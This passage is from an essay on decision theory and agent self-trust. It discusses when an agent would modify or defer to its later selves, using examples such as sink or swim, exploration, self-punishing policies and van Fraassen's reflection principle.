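One assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the action it will actually take. A causal decision theorist can violate this. Suppose it shows one side of a coin to a very good predictor and gets a utility of 1 if the predictor guesses wrong. It may value showing heads and showing tails at 0.5 each, because it thinks it is equally likely to show either side. Yet it values "whatever I show" at 0, because it has always lost. An evidential decision theorist values all three at 0.

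The proof also assumes a form of fairness and an agent that can work out what a rival program would do next. The post illustrates the second assumption with a world that rewards the agent for performing the "hamster dance". If the agent isn't sure of the steps but a rival program can perform them, the agent has reason to become that program. But if the agent can work out the program's next move, it can copy the move and remain as it is.

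The last assumption is that the agent trusts its later expectations about utility, at least once it has learned what it will do. Suppose a rival program looks like a strictly better successor. By the next turn, the agent's later self will know what the rival would do and can do the same. The later self picks the action with the highest expected utility, so by its own estimate it does at least as well as the rival. The present self trusts that estimate, so it can't think the rival is strictly better. In the discussion that followed, the author became less confident that the trust assumption holds as widely as the proof may need.

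The argument fails if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 0, and once in a hundred turns the agent tosses a coin to choose between them. The expected value of its next choice is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95, while a program that never explores would get 10. The agent therefore strictly prefers a successor that doesn't explore.

The agent can't easily do without exploration, though. To calculate an action's expected utility, it asks what would happen if it took that action, and this question has no clear answer if the agent is certain it won't take it. Its beliefs can then become self-fulfilling. If the agent thinks it would take an action only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will expect the action to go badly, so it will never take it and never find out that it was wrong.

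The agent would gain 0.05 by forcing the better action at the next turn. But it has the same reason to force its choice at every later turn, and if it did, it would stop exploring. Each modification would be as small as possible and look like an improvement, but together they would remove the agent's means of correcting its mistakes.

### Sink or swim

To deal with the irradiated robot, Wyeth proposed an agent that predicts its own actions and plans only one step ahead. Wyeth illustrates a drawback of this design with *sink or swim*, an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. Once in the water, it could swim across or choose to sink. The best policy is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it will swim may stay ashore, and then it never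 finds out that it would have swum.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. Jumping is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance that it will swim is more than about 91 per cent. At 80 per cent, it values jumping at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it stays.

Forcing one policy-point, "if in the water, swim", fixes this. Jumping is then worth 10, and the agent would give up nearly that much to make the modification, even though it changes nothing in the agent's policy, because the agent would have swum anyway. The agent only needs to be sure of what it will do, so good evidence about its own behavior would work just as well. If it remembered falling in several times and always swimming back, it might not need to modify itself.

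AIXI would jump without hesitation because it assumes it will carry out its plans. The same assumption is why it keeps returning to the irradiated room. Wyeth thinks there may be an unavoidable trade-off between trusting one's plans and being able to learn that something can interfere with them.

He also tried to prove that modest self-knowledge is enough for good decisions. In his theorem, an agent acts nearly optimally if it gives a high enough probability to a correct hypothesis about the world combined with the hypothesis that it will keep following its own decision rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the proof overlooked that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't expect to take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special kind of "cooperative" oracle (an idealised device for predicting other agents) might repair the result.

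Sink or swim shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will follow its decision rule, and that the rule tells it to stay ashore. It thinks it would jump only if a fault made it jump, and that the fault would then drown it. So when it considers jumping, it considers only cases in which it drowns. Staying looks best, so the rule tells it to stay, as it expected. The agent's beliefs are consistent and it is almost certain that it will act rationally, but it gets 0 when it could have had 10.

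In this version, forcing itself to swim helps only if the agent expects the modification to withstand the fault.

### Later selves that punish

An agent can also do badly when each of its selves predicts the others perfectly. Suppose a robot can carry zero, one or two parcels a day, each parcel is worth 1, and each day counts for 90 per cent as much as the day before. All its selves have the same utility function, and they follow this policy: carry one parcel if every earlier self carried one, and otherwise carry none. (The example is ours.)

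| What today's self does | What later selves do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| carries one | carry one each day | 10 |
| carries two | carry none | 2 |
| carries none | carry none | 0 |

Carrying one parcel is the best today's self can do, given what the other selves will do. The same is true on every later day, so each self on this path acts rationally given its correct beliefs about the others. But if they all carried two parcels, the total would be worth 20.

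Game theorists have long known of such cases. *Folk theorems* are results about games that the same players repeat many times. According to *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, they usually show that such a game has very many equilibria in which the players punish anyone who departs from the expected pattern. The robot's case is odder than most because the selves that punish want exactly what the punished self wants and lose just as much from the punishment.

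Forcing one policy-point doesn't help. If the robot carries one parcel today and forces itself to carry two tomorrow, later selves will see the departure and carry none, so the total falls from 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If it carries two today and forces itself to carry two on each of the next five days, the total is still only about 9.4. Forcing six days raises the total to about 10.4, which is more than the original 10. To get the full 20, the robot would have to change its responses on every later day.

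So if the robot can force only one response, it has no modification that it prefers to leaving its later selves alone. By Demski and colleagues' definition, it trusts them. As with the cyclist who trusted a self who would ride on ice, the available change is worse than the fault it would correct.

However, the robot's policy has a weakness, because it relies on a threat that a self wouldn't want to follow through on when the time came. If one self carries two parcels, the next self is supposed to carry none. But later selves will carry none whatever that next self does, so it would gain 2 by carrying two as well.

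We can require that each self's action be the best available after *every* history, including those that never happen. With these figures, only a result of 20 meets this requirement. Let v be the policy's lowest value across all histories. Whatever has happened, today's self can carry two parcels and leave the next self with at least v, so its own value is at least 2 + 0.9v. This holds after the worst history too, so v is at least 2 + 0.9v, and therefore at least 20. The argument works because each day's reward depends only on that day's action. In the two-button problem, where the payoff depends on both presses together, the agent may still get stuck.

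The requirement also rules out threats that an agent would do well to carry out, such as retaliation that harms the agent too but deters an attack. An agent that keeps its commitments even when they no longer benefit it can make useful threats against others, but it can also hold itself to a pointless threat.

### Deferring to later beliefs and to later choices

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule in 1984 about trusting one's later beliefs. By his *reflection principle*, if you suppose that you will later give some claim a probability of r, you should give it a probability of r now, on that supposition. In symbols:

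P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

The cyclist from the first section can use this principle to decide whether to leave tomorrow's choice open. Tonight she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of frost, and in the morning she will hear a forecast before she chooses, without looking outside. The forecast has a 25 per cent chance of raising her probability of frost to 70 per cent, and otherwise it will lower it to 10 per cent. If she commits tonight, her best option is to cycle, which is worth 8. If she waits, she will take the bus after a bad forecast, for 6, and cycle after a good one, for 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. On average, waiting is worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 9.2 = 8.4. She can't predict what she will choose, but she has good reason to think it will be better than any choice she could make tonight.

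Besides the reflection principle, her reasoning requires that she expect to have the same utility function tomorrow and to choose whatever has the highest expected utility by her beliefs at the time.

The standard counterexamples to the principle involve later beliefs that are worse than present ones. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it may expect to be 99 per cent sure tonight that she can fly, but that is no reason to be that sure now. In William Talbott's example, a man is eating spaghetti for dinner, and in a year he will have forgotten the meal. If he eats spaghetti one night in ten, he will then think there is a 10 per cent probability that he ate it that night. He shouldn't adopt that probability during the meal.

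Van Fraassen used a Dutch book argument to defend the principle that a person's present beliefs should defer to her later ones. If they don't, a bookie who knows this can offer her some bets now and others later, so that she loses money overall. Christensen replied that a bookie could do the same to a husband and wife who disagree, by betting with each of them, and this doesn't oblige either to adopt the other's beliefs. We find the reply convincing. The argument shows that a person can lose money overall when her earlier and later selves disagree, but it doesn't show which self is right. Most philosophers would accept the principle for someone who expects to learn from evidence, forget nothing and keep reasoning well.

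Trusting one's later choices differs from trusting one's later beliefs, because good choices don't always require good beliefs. The man who forgets his dinner has no reason to modify himself unless a later decision depends on what he ate, and in that case he can write a note. The woman who takes the drug has more reason to worry, since she may step off a balcony. She could force one policy-point, so that she stays indoors when she feels sure that she can fly. Her belief would still be mistaken, but its most dangerous result would be removed. If the belief would affect her behaviour in many other situations, she would do better not to take the drug.

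An agent can also have good reason to accept its later beliefs but object to its later choices. In counterfactual mugging, an updating agent that sees the coin land heads is right about the coin, and its earlier self objects only to its refusal to pay. Better evidence or clearer thinking after the flip wouldn't help, because the later self has made no mistake about the facts.
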